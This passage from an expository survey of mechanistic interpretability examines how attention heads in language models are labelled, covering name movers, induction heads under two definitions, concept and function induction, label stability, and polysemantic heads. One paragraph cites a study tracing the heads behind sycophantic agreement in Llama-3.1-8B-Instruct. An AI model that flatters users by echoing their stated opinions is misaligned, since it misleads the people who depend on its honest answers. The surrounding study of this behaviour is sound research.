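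These percentages depend on how the researchers divided up the relations. A head that maps countries to both capitals and languages has two labels but counts as having one category. It might also have only one function. If attending to "France" raises the scores of "Paris", "French" and several other words connected with France, that one loose association would be enough to pass both tests. Conversely, a head can do several unrelated things that fall in one category.

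The catalogue agrees well with earlier work on names. MAPS labelled all three name movers in GPT-2 small as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backup name movers.

The other 15 heads had no role in the Mary-and-John circuit. When Elhelo and Geva made them attend to a name, their outputs had a correlation of 0.94 with their weight-based scores, so the labels probably describe correctly what these heads do when they attend to a name. They may copy names in other tasks, or they may rarely attend to names at all.

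### Letting a language model describe the rest

A list of 20 relations will miss most of what heads do. For a more open-ended catalogue, Elhelo and Geva measured how much each head's OV matrix stretches or shrinks every token's embedding:

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}\, e_t \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. They took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, listed for each the five tokens the head raises most, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to describe any pattern. One Pythia 6.9B head mapped "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". A head in GPT-2 xl mapped "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

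They ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads. They counted a pattern as visible if it held for at least 20 of the roughly 30 tokens. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time. GPT-4o described a pattern for 95% of the heads where the students saw one, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

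In 87% of the errors, however, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students could not see. These cases make up about 17% of all the heads in the sample. Since GPT-4o gave descriptions for a little over 60% of heads, roughly a quarter of the descriptions in such a catalogue would refer to patterns that people can't find. A reader who looks up one head can't tell whether its description is among them.

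The students also saw GPT-4o's description, which could have made a doubtful pattern easier to notice. They judged only whether the description fitted the list of tokens, not whether it predicted the head's behaviour on text. A head that maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" might do something different with the tens of thousands of tokens that were not on its list.

The choice of tokens strongly affects what the labeller sees. An older method took the highest entries anywhere in the matrix instead of choosing the most stretched tokens first. In GPT-2 xl, the pairs selected by the two methods overlapped by an average of only 1% (shared pairs divided by all distinct pairs). Two careful labellers could therefore describe the same head differently, each accurately for the list they had read.

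Automatic labels can also be compared with published ones instead of being judged by people, but this is risky for famous heads. The roles in the Mary-and-John circuit have been public since 2022, so a recent language model may have seen them in training. If it labels head 9.9 of GPT-2 small a name mover, it could be repeating the published label instead of interpreting an experiment. A correct list of roles can also accompany a wrong explanation, as in the GPT-5 account in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, which is mistaken about how the S-inhibition heads work.

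The MAPS procedure avoids most of this problem because GPT-4o received only lists of tokens, without the model's name or the head's number. An agent that runs its own experiments usually needs to know which head it is studying. One could ask it for the labels before it runs any experiments, renumber the heads, or test it on a newly trained model that has no published labels. If its answers are as good before the experiments as after, their agreement with the literature is weak evidence of its skill at interpretation.

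### Combining names from different tests

Surveys instead build catalogues from labels that other researchers have assigned. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts heads into four stages modelled on human problem-solving. In *knowledge recalling*, the model retrieves relevant facts it has learned. In *in-context identification*, it picks out the structure, grammar and meaning of the text it has been given. *Latent reasoning* combines the two to reach a conclusion, and *expression preparation* prepares the answer for output. The model can move back and forth between stages.

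This is a convenient map of a scattered literature, especially for someone who wants to know what kinds of heads people have reported. But a stage is a claim about a head's place in a larger computation, and many head names rest on tests that don't measure that. Here are some names that might appear side by side:

| Name | What a head had to do to qualify | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Change the logits through a direct path | Sentences with two names |
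| Induction head | Attend to the token after an earlier match | Repeated random tokens |
| Successor head | Rank the next item first for over half the tokens | None, weights only |
| Retrieval head | Attend most to a hidden token as the model outputs it, at least 10% of the time | Long texts |
| Name-copying head (MAPS) | Rank a name at the top for at least 15% of names | None, weights only |

Once a catalogue drops the second and third columns, readers will find it hard to tell when two entries disagree. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small could appear as a name mover, a name copier and an induction head, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it must have three functions. If the catalogue allows only one label per head, the label depends on which test the compiler prefers.

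Zheng and colleagues leave out work on BERT because they consider many of its conclusions outdated. That makes sense for a list of heads in current models, but the BERT studies still offer useful methods, such as comparing a supposed grammar head with a rule that always picks the next word. A survey organised by what heads do can easily leave out controls like this, because they are part of how the heads were tested.

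### Do the labels stay the same?

A catalogue is useful only if someone who repeats the measurement gets similar labels. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and then has to produce the target.

The study labelled each head by its average attention from the last position. A head is labelled "previous-token" if it puts more than 0.20 of its attention on the token before, "start-token" if it puts more than 0.30 on the first position, and "induction" if it puts more than 0.15 on the earlier occurrence of the current word. The study also divided each score by its threshold and required the highest result to be at least 1.5 times the next. If no label meets both conditions, a head whose attention is widely spread is labelled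 "diffuse".

With new sets of words, 77% to 87% of the labels stayed the same. Some of the changes probably come from small differences near a threshold. Suppose a head puts 0.31 of its attention on the previous token, 0.30 on the first position and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19 positions. The first two scores are 1.55 and 1.00 times their thresholds, so the head is labelled a previous-token head. If the 0.31 falls to 0.29, the ratio drops below 1.5 and the label changes to diffuse. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels.

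Overall agreement can also be high when agreement on rare labels is low. In Pythia-1.4b, 67% of heads were start-token heads and 27% were diffuse, so about half the labels would still match if they were shuffled at random. Only about 2% were induction heads, so overall agreement would barely change if every induction label moved to a different head. A catalogue would be more informative if it reported agreement separately for each label.

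The "induction" label in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* depends heavily on the definition used. The heads it calls "induction" heads are duplicate-token heads by the usual definitions, under which an induction head would attend to the answer in this task. The paper acknowledges this and reports that switching to the usual definition leaves 86.9% of labels unchanged. But going by the published percentages, only about 27 of the 1,088 heads had the induction label, whereas 100 showed the usual induction pattern, so the two definitions mostly agree about which heads are *not* induction heads.

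### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Labels based on circuits raise a further problem because a repeated search may find a different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections between a model's components when they have little effect on the output. The study ran it with words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and with a mixture weighted by frequency. It ran each of these five conditions three times in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

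The circuits looked quite different. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model. It does not by itself establish that the model processes rare and common words with different circuits, or justify labelling some heads accordingly.

Tests of what the circuits do mostly contradict this. When the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one, accuracy in the other conditions improved 81% to 97% as much as in that one. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared set lacked. Swapping internal activations between bands also transferred the right answer at least 94% of the time in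 these models.

A method that always reported circuits as interchangeable would give the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on a task where the circuits should not be interchangeable. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on the first token. In six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the main result much more convincing.

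The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words were larger, since the difference did not appear in a second task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at every position together, so the study can't rule out differences in the positions where the model uses it.

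The well-known heads were stable, which is the most encouraging finding for role labels. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the usual induction pattern were in the part of the circuit shared by every condition. Previous-token heads were also more common in this shared part than elsewhere, while start-token heads were rarer. Connections found in only one condition were much less reliable, with about 1% appearing in all three runs. A head's presence in or absence from a single automatically found circuit is therefore weak evidence about whether it has a role.

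Listing heads without their connections can make an explanation look more complete than it is. When the researchers kept only the chosen connections of the fully shared core, its accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models. When they kept every outgoing connection from the same components, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. A catalogue of heads corresponds more closely to the second test, which includes connections that nobody has identified as part of the mechanism.

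### Changes with training and scale

Labels can also become inaccurate as a model continues to train. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed the Mary-and-John circuit and successor heads through 300 billion tokens of Pythia training, and compared models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises the results as showing that the algorithm stayed stable while individual components fluctuated. The statement "this model has name movers" may therefore stay true for much longer than "head 9.9 is a name mover", so a catalogue needs to include the checkpoint it describes.

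The same distinction applies across model sizes. MAPS found heads for capitals in all six models, but you can't infer anything about a head from the head with the same number in another model. The strength of a relation can also differ between models. The best country-to-capital head scores 0.98 in GPT-2 xl and 0.49 in Llama-3.1 8B, even though the test accepts the top 25 tokens for Llama and only the top 10 for GPT-2 xl.

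A correlation found by pooling models of different sizes may not hold within a single model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a correlation of 0.96 between a circuit's relative size and the share of its connections common to all conditions across the whole collection, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The pooled correlation came from differences between the models, so it is not a sound basis for predictions about the circuits inside one of them.

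## Induction heads: one name with two definitions

"Induction head" is probably the best-known role label. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) calls induction the most-studied circuit in mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues introduced the label in 2021 for heads that use a particular mechanism. A year later, Olsson and colleagues redefined it by what a head does on repeated random tokens, so a head can meet their definition without anyone knowing how it works.

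### The mechanism in two-layer models

To continue the sequence A B … A with B, a head at the second A has to attend to B because B follows the first A. No head can do this alone, because its attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares. In the two-layer, attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the first A to the vector at B's position.

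Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $P$ for the previous-token head's OV matrix. If that head puts all its attention one place back, the residual stream at position $j$ becomes $e_j + P e_{j-1}$. Leaving out what the same head adds at the current position $i$, the induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ is, before scaling,

$$e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,(e_j + P e_{j-1}) = e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^{\top} W_{QK} P\, e_{j-1}$$

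The term with $e_{j-1}$ compares the current token with the token before position $j$, and it exists only because of the earlier head. For induction, $W_{QK}P$ must give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. In the sequence A B C D A B C D, a head at the second B then attends to the first C, because a B comes just before it. The head's OV circuit raises the logit of C.

Elhage and colleagues call this connection K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys. They checked it with the eigenvalue measure they had used for copying. In all the induction heads they found, the eigenvalues were strongly positive for both the OV circuit and the part of the QK circuit that does the matching.

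### Another route, using positions

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, which makes a different method possible. Olsson and colleagues call it "pointer arithmetic" and report evidence of it in GPT-2. In A B C D A B C D, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second B (position 6) to the first B (position 2) and copies its position vector. The induction head's query weights turn "position 2" into "position 3", so the head attends to the first C.

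In this version, the earlier head is a duplicate-token head, and its output feeds into the induction head's queries instead of its keys. Both versions would get the same scores on repeated random tokens, but removing the previous-token heads would disable only the version that uses keys. Wang and colleagues found that two previous-token heads in GPT-2 small feed into the induction heads' keys, so those induction heads use the keys at least in part.

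According to the illustrated guide *Induction heads*, the pointer method seems to form less easily because the model has to move position information between tokens and then calculate with it. The guide adds that much of this depends on the architecture. Many newer models, such as Gemma-2, encode position by rotating the queries and keys. They add no position vectors to the residual stream, so a head has none to copy.

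### A definition by behaviour

Olsson and colleagues admitted that the 2021 paper had been "a bit vague on the exact definition" and had used the term for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, where MLP layers make the weights much harder to analyse. They therefore defined an induction head by two properties it shows on repeated random tokens. *Prefix matching* means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and *copying* means raising the logit of the attended token.

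This definition leaves open how the head finds the right token. Olsson and colleagues treated the match with the 2021 mechanism as something to show separately, and only for small models. They also wanted to show that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. They studied 34 models and graded their best evidence as follows:

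| Induction heads account for | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, none of them in the larger series of models. For those models, the main evidence is that induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning suddenly improves. Olsson and colleagues point out that other kinds of head that depend on earlier heads could form at the same time, and that in large models these could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

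One of their experiments connects the two definitions. Models with a single layer can't use K-composition, and they normally develop neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues gave each head a learned number $\alpha$ that lets it mix the previous position's key into the current one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing supplies the one-place shift that would otherwise require a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the shift is what ordinary one-layer models lack. It is weaker evidence about large models, where shifted keys could help without being the main mechanism.

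### Variengien's objection

Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the Mary-and-John circuit, argued in *Some common confusion about induction heads* (2023) that researchers often confuse the two definitions. He started from the point that the two-head circuit is only the simplest way to produce induction. If an earlier head attended further back, an induction head could match a longer prefix and predict B after X A B … X A. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned this possibility. After they fixed a software bug, their corrected diagram showed that two induction heads in their model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. A stricter test called causal scrubbing likewise suggested that the heads use more than the simple circuit.

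If the simple circuit is incomplete even in a two-layer model, the behavioural test can hardly establish it in a large one. Variengien thinks many readers miss this because introductions tend to explain the circuit and then say that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. The explanation comes from tiny models, while the claim about in-context learning relies on scores from much larger ones. A reader could easily conclude that researchers know how a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model works, when they have measured only its behaviour on random tokens.

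Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. This had not changed much by 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside* described the two-head circuit as sufficient in the small model and the mechanism in larger models as "more complex".

The most speculative part of the argument concerns the random tokens. Variengien suspects that some heads process context in complicated ways on ordinary text. Random tokens remove every useful pattern except repetition, so induction may just be what these heads fall back on when nothing else works. Three heads that Olsson and colleagues picked out in their 13-billion-parameter model fit this suspicion:

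| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When the same text appears in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word, even when the word order differs. The pattern-matching head attends to earlier lines of the same type. At "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird". About 65% of its attention goes to the right lines. Nobody could have predicted either behaviour from the scores in the table.

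Olsson and colleagues instead suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, in the same way that translating English into English is just copying. On this view, a translation head does the same thing on random tokens as it does on French, so induction is not a fallback. The scores fit both readings. Choosing between them would require knowing whether the head uses the same matching process in both cases.

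A result from Gemma-2-2B counts against the fallback idea for at least one head. Head 15.0 has the highest induction score in the model, 0.94. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* compared its output at individual positions in generic text with what token types alone would predict. The deviation was only 0.070, which ranked 203rd out of 208 heads. A head that did complicated things with context would probably deviate more, so this one looks like a specialist that does little until a sequence repeats. But when the paper averaged outputs by token type before comparing them, the same head ranked third.

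### A score as a detector

An obvious reply to Variengien is that the scores were only meant as a quick way to find heads worth studying. Variengien largely accepts this and thinks it explains why Olsson and colleagues, who had written that real heads show the two properties imperfectly and to varying degrees, used continuous scores instead of a yes-or-no test. Scores used this way don't need to reveal the mechanism, and these have the advantage of working for both the key and the pointer methods.

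This is a fair defence of the 2022 paper, but later work often turns the scores back into labels. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) runs a model on 50 random tokens repeated once and labels the top $K$ heads by induction score, where

$$K = \max(\min(K_{\text{elbow}}, K_{0.1}), K_{0.3})$$

$K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3, and $K_{\text{elbow}}$ is the rank at which the sorted scores level off. Suppose 20 heads score above 0.1 and 11 score above 0.3. If the elbow is at rank 8, $K$ is 11, and no head with a score below 0.3 gets the label. If the elbow is at rank 15, $K$ is 15, and four heads with scores below 0.3 get the label. Since the paper applies the rule to a model before and after fine-tuning, a head could gain or lose the label because other heads' scores changed.

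Fixed thresholds can also be hard to apply across models. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, the highest normalised induction score was close to 1 in models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters but well below 0.5 in a model with 1 billion, so a threshold of 0.5 would identify no induction heads in the largest model.

Researchers also disagree about whether to test for copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head. It cites earlier work that removed heads starting with those that copied least, and found that total copying ability fell almost linearly from the start. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying score won't separate induction heads from the rest.

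*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in its search for the training examples that strengthen induction heads. A version of its method that measured only attention did worse than one that used the whole head. Both results could be right, since copying may be too common to help find candidate heads yet essential to what a chosen head does. The choice of definition matters for a head like the translation head, which scores high on prefix matching and low on copying.

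Low induction scores need to be interpreted at least as carefully as high ones. In a comment under the post, Variengien described an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant part of a head's context with random text from the dataset. For some heads with low induction scores, this noticeably worsened the model's use of context. Variengien didn't know what these heads were doing. They could have been doing a looser form of induction that random tokens don't trigger, or something else.

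### Copying words instead of tokens

Heads of this looser kind exist. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models have one set of heads that copies tokens and another, which they call concept induction heads, that copies whole words or names. The word "waxwing", for example, may consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies the whole word should carry information about "ax" before the model reaches "w".

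To test this, Feucht and colleagues wrote a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the string and the word's first token, "w". In a second run, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then patched one head's output from the first run into the second, at the position just before "w", and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. To find token-level heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token.

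In all four models tested, few heads scored among the highest on both tests. The two groups of heads also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", its token-level heads attended to the word's first token and its concept-level heads attended to the last.

Removing Llama-2-7B's top concept-level heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. Without its top token-level heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases. With 32 token-level heads removed, it often paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in an equivalent but more compact form. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

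Some concept-level heads reached 0.20 on Feucht and colleagues' version of the prefix-matching score, which would pass a threshold of 0.1 but fail one of 0.3. Others also copy individual tokens. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7B, for example, had the third-highest token-copying score and also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word.

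Because heads can copy concepts as well as tokens, the standard scores cannot rule out every form of induction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. Ordinary induction could produce the same evidence when the opinion and the answer share a token, so the paper tested every head for prefix matching and copying. Seven heads passed both tests, and the paper concluded that the opinion heads do not use the generic copying mechanism. The opinion heads also carried opinions that shared no tokens with the answer. Token-level copying is therefore an unlikely explanation, but concept-level induction would fit both results.

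### Which earlier occurrence?

In ordinary text, a word may appear many times and be followed by something different each time. The usual test seldom covers this case because it repeats a random string once, so each token normally has only one earlier successor. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B on text with several repetitions.

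Saanum and Schulz first repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. Head 15.1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, 15.6 to the first, and 15.4 about equally to all of them. Head 15.7 also spread its attention across the repetitions, but included the tokens around the expected one. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to it.

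They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in a mixed order. The versions contained the same words, so a head that matched only the current word should not attend more to one version than another. Most of the heads attended more to the version that matched. Head 15.7 spread its attention over all the versions for the first three repetitions, then concentrated it on the matching one.

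A head that matched two or three tokens instead of one could tell the versions apart. Variengien described this longer prefix matching, but it doesn't obviously explain why 15.7 took three repetitions to settle. Saanum and Schulz suggest some form of learning from prediction errors, but this is a guess, since they looked only at attention and only at variations on one phrase.

### Copying a rule

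Ye and colleagues use the term "function induction" for how Gemma-2 (9B) continues "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?" with 7. At the last "=", six heads attend to the answers after the earlier "=" signs. This is the usual induction pattern, but copying those answers would produce 3 or 5. The heads instead help the model add one to the true sum.

Replacing these heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition problems cut accuracy from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to answering 6. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Ye and colleagues then added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt where the model only has to repeat a number, such as "2=2, 3=?". Each head shifted the prediction differently. Head 39.7 made the next number up more likely, 28.6 made the number below less likely, and 32.1 made all larger digits more likely. Together, the heads roughly added one to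 the number.

This circuit resembles the one in two-layer models in that previous-token heads feed the heads that attend to the earlier answers. Ye and colleagues found this connection in the later heads' values, however, whereas in the 2021 mechanism it runs through the keys. The previous-token heads here therefore affect what the later heads move, not where they attend. A connection through the keys could also exist, but the experiment would probably have missed it, because path patching detects only differences between prompts, and the ordinary and off-by-one prompts have their "=" signs in the same places.

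Function induction also resembles what function-vector heads do, which is to carry a representation of the task a prompt demonstrates. In Llama-2 (7B), however, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between the two sets of heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that function-vector heads are also distinct from induction heads, although some had high induction scores early in training that fell as their function-vector scores rose.

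### Matching a rhyme

Function induction keeps the usual attention pattern but changes what the head writes. A head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, does the reverse. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying attention heads and used it to examine this head on a poem in which one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam". At "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so exact matching can't explain this.

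Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into pairs of features, which are directions in the model's activations that stand for something recognisable. In the most important pair, the query feature was for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and the key feature was for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head matches on sound. The key feature encodes what came just before the line break, much as the keys do in Elhage and colleagues' circuit. The OV circuit then copies literally. A line-break feature at the attended position raises the prediction of a line break.

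This breakdown explains one pair of positions in one poem, so it doesn't establish a general rule for the head, but it gives some support to Olsson and colleagues' idea that literal copying is a special case of something broader. In the same text, the head also does ordinary induction, attending from the end of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

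### What the name still conveys

These heads differ both in what they match and in what they take from the earlier text:

| Kind of induction | What makes the earlier place a match | What the head takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | The same token | The next token |
| Concept-level | The same token, or possibly a related word | The whole next word |
| Context-sensitive | The same token in the same surroundings | Probably the next token |
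| Function | An earlier "=" sign | Part of a rule |
| Rhyme | The same vowel sound | A line break |

Under both definitions, the head finds an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and uses what came after it. So if you change the earlier passage, you should expect the head's attention or output to change, which wouldn't be true of a head that had simply memorised common word pairs. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* found that removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores harms few-shot learning, so the class is useful for choosing what to study.

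Some evidence suggests that token-level induction heads also have similar weights across models. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* used the weights to calculate how strongly each head's attention depends on rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores depended on it less, with correlations of −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all ranked in the lowest 7% to 30% for dependence. Low dependence makes sense for heads that match content wherever it occurs. The paper calls it "necessary but not sufficient" for induction. The correlation supports "not sufficient" better than "necessary", since ten heads per model can't rule out exceptions.

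The name "induction head" does not specify a mechanism. The behavioural definition combines a pattern claim and an effect claim, both limited to repeated random tokens. The 2021 definition adds a circuit-role claim about an earlier previous-token head, which few people have tested in large models. Variengien notes that Neel Nanda's glossary uses "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behaviour. This distinction would prevent the most common confusion, but it still gives the rhyme-matching head and a literal copier the same name. To tell them apart, a label would also have to specify what the head matches and what it copies.

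## Heads that do several things

The rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5 also does ordinary induction, but the two can be seen as one behaviour. Other heads have behaviours with no obvious connection. A *polysemantic* head performs two or more unrelated behaviours on different inputs, so a single role label describes only part of what it does. A *monosemantic* head has one behaviour, even if it works on many kinds of text.

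It is hard to decide whether a head's behaviours are unrelated. A shared description is useful only if it predicts cases that nobody used in writing it. A head that copies "with", "from" and "to" has one behaviour, because "copies prepositions" covers all three and also predicts what the head will do with "under". Another head might attend from closing brackets to opening ones and from surnames to first names. "Links the second half of a pair to the first" covers both, but it also predicts attention from "Juliet" to "Romeo". If the head doesn't do this, the description is just a list of two behaviours.

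The number of labels a head has is weak evidence of how many things it does, because one behaviour can fit several labels. Grammar heads that also count as local heads are one example, and heads in several MAPS categories may be another.

### Three patterns in a small head

In 2023, researchers noticed that head 1.4 of a four-layer, attention-only model acted as a previous-token head in one part of a coding prompt and as an induction head in another. To see what else it did, they took 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code. Each position gives one row of attention weights, so there were about 5 million rows. They labelled a row only if one behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. In the largest group of rows, the head attended to a few preceding tokens. In the second largest it was inactive, and the third largest fitted no label.

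The unlabeled rows still had patterns. About 87% of rows at line breaks followed by three or seven spaces fitted no label, and the researchers believe most of these attend to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

They then built prompts that should trigger each of three behaviours. At the one position where the behaviour mattered, they forced the head to attend only to the start token:

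| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Probability of right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Matching indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions had little effect. The model therefore uses all three patterns, at least on prompts built to show them. It is less clear whether they are three separate behaviours. In the researchers' example of the induction prompts, the head attended from an indented line break, just as it does when it matches indentation, so these two patterns might share part of their mechanism. The researchers made little progress in explaining how the head produces any of the three.

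### A successor head that completes acronyms

Gould and colleagues found a similar mixture in a larger model. They ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens and replaced the direct contribution of its successor head, 12.0, with the head's average output. They then used simple rules to sort the cases where this made the model's prediction worse.

A case counted as succession if the correct token was the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most, and as copying if the correct token was itself one of those five. It counted as an acronym if the correct token was an acronym ending in the first letter of the most-attended word. For example, the head helped the model predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". A case counted as "greater-than" if the correct token came later in a sequence than an attended token but was not its successor, such as "third" after "first".

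Succession, the task the head is named for, accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss, and 28.7% fitted none of the four categories.

Four categories don't necessarily mean four separate behaviours. Gould and colleagues also found that the head's OV weights favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones. If attending to "first" raises the score for "second" a lot and "third" somewhat less, the same weights will produce succession in one text and "greater-than" in another. Acronyms are much stronger evidence of polysemanticity, because you wouldn't expect "MT" from a rule about order. Succession and acronym completion can even compete at the same point in a text. Gould and colleagues point out that "the First Limited Corporation," could continue with "Second" or with "FLC".

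### Reading all 144 heads of GPT-2 small

These cases came to light because someone was already studying the head. To find out how common they are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at every head in GPT-2 small. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, which divides into one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$. The head's share of the feature is

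$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Kissane and colleagues measured each head's share of a feature, which would be about 0.08 if the feature drew equally on all 12 heads. For every head, they examined the ten features in which it had the largest share. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. They concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

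The figure could be wrong in either direction. An annotator who reads only ten features can easily miss a rarer behaviour, so the 14 heads are only candidates. The annotator may also fail to see what the features have in common. All ten features of head 5.10 responded to the general context of a passage and raised words related to it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but "context head" would be a reasonable single label. Eight more heads had only one or two features that didn't fit.

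Head 9.9, the name mover that also scores fairly high for induction, may be monosemantic. Its features all involved copying, usually of names.

The autoencoder features of one polysemantic head, 10.2, suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and continues web addresses with base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Kissane and colleagues checked this without the autoencoder by ablating each head in layer 10 in turn on artificial prompts for each task. Ablating 10.2 hurt the model most on both tasks.

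This confirms that the head matters for both tasks, and more than its neighbours in the same layer. It doesn't show that the head does the two tasks in different ways. Base64 strings contain digits, so the tasks could overlap somewhat, though copying a digit and guessing the next part of a random-looking string otherwise seem to have little in common. This is also only one check on an estimate that covers 130 heads.

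### Two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

The clearest example so far comes from Luger and colleagues. Earlier work had described a head in the early layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 as a line-width head. It attends from a line break to the previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the width of the current line. Luger and colleagues looked at the head on a broad sample of text and found that it also does two other things. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined.

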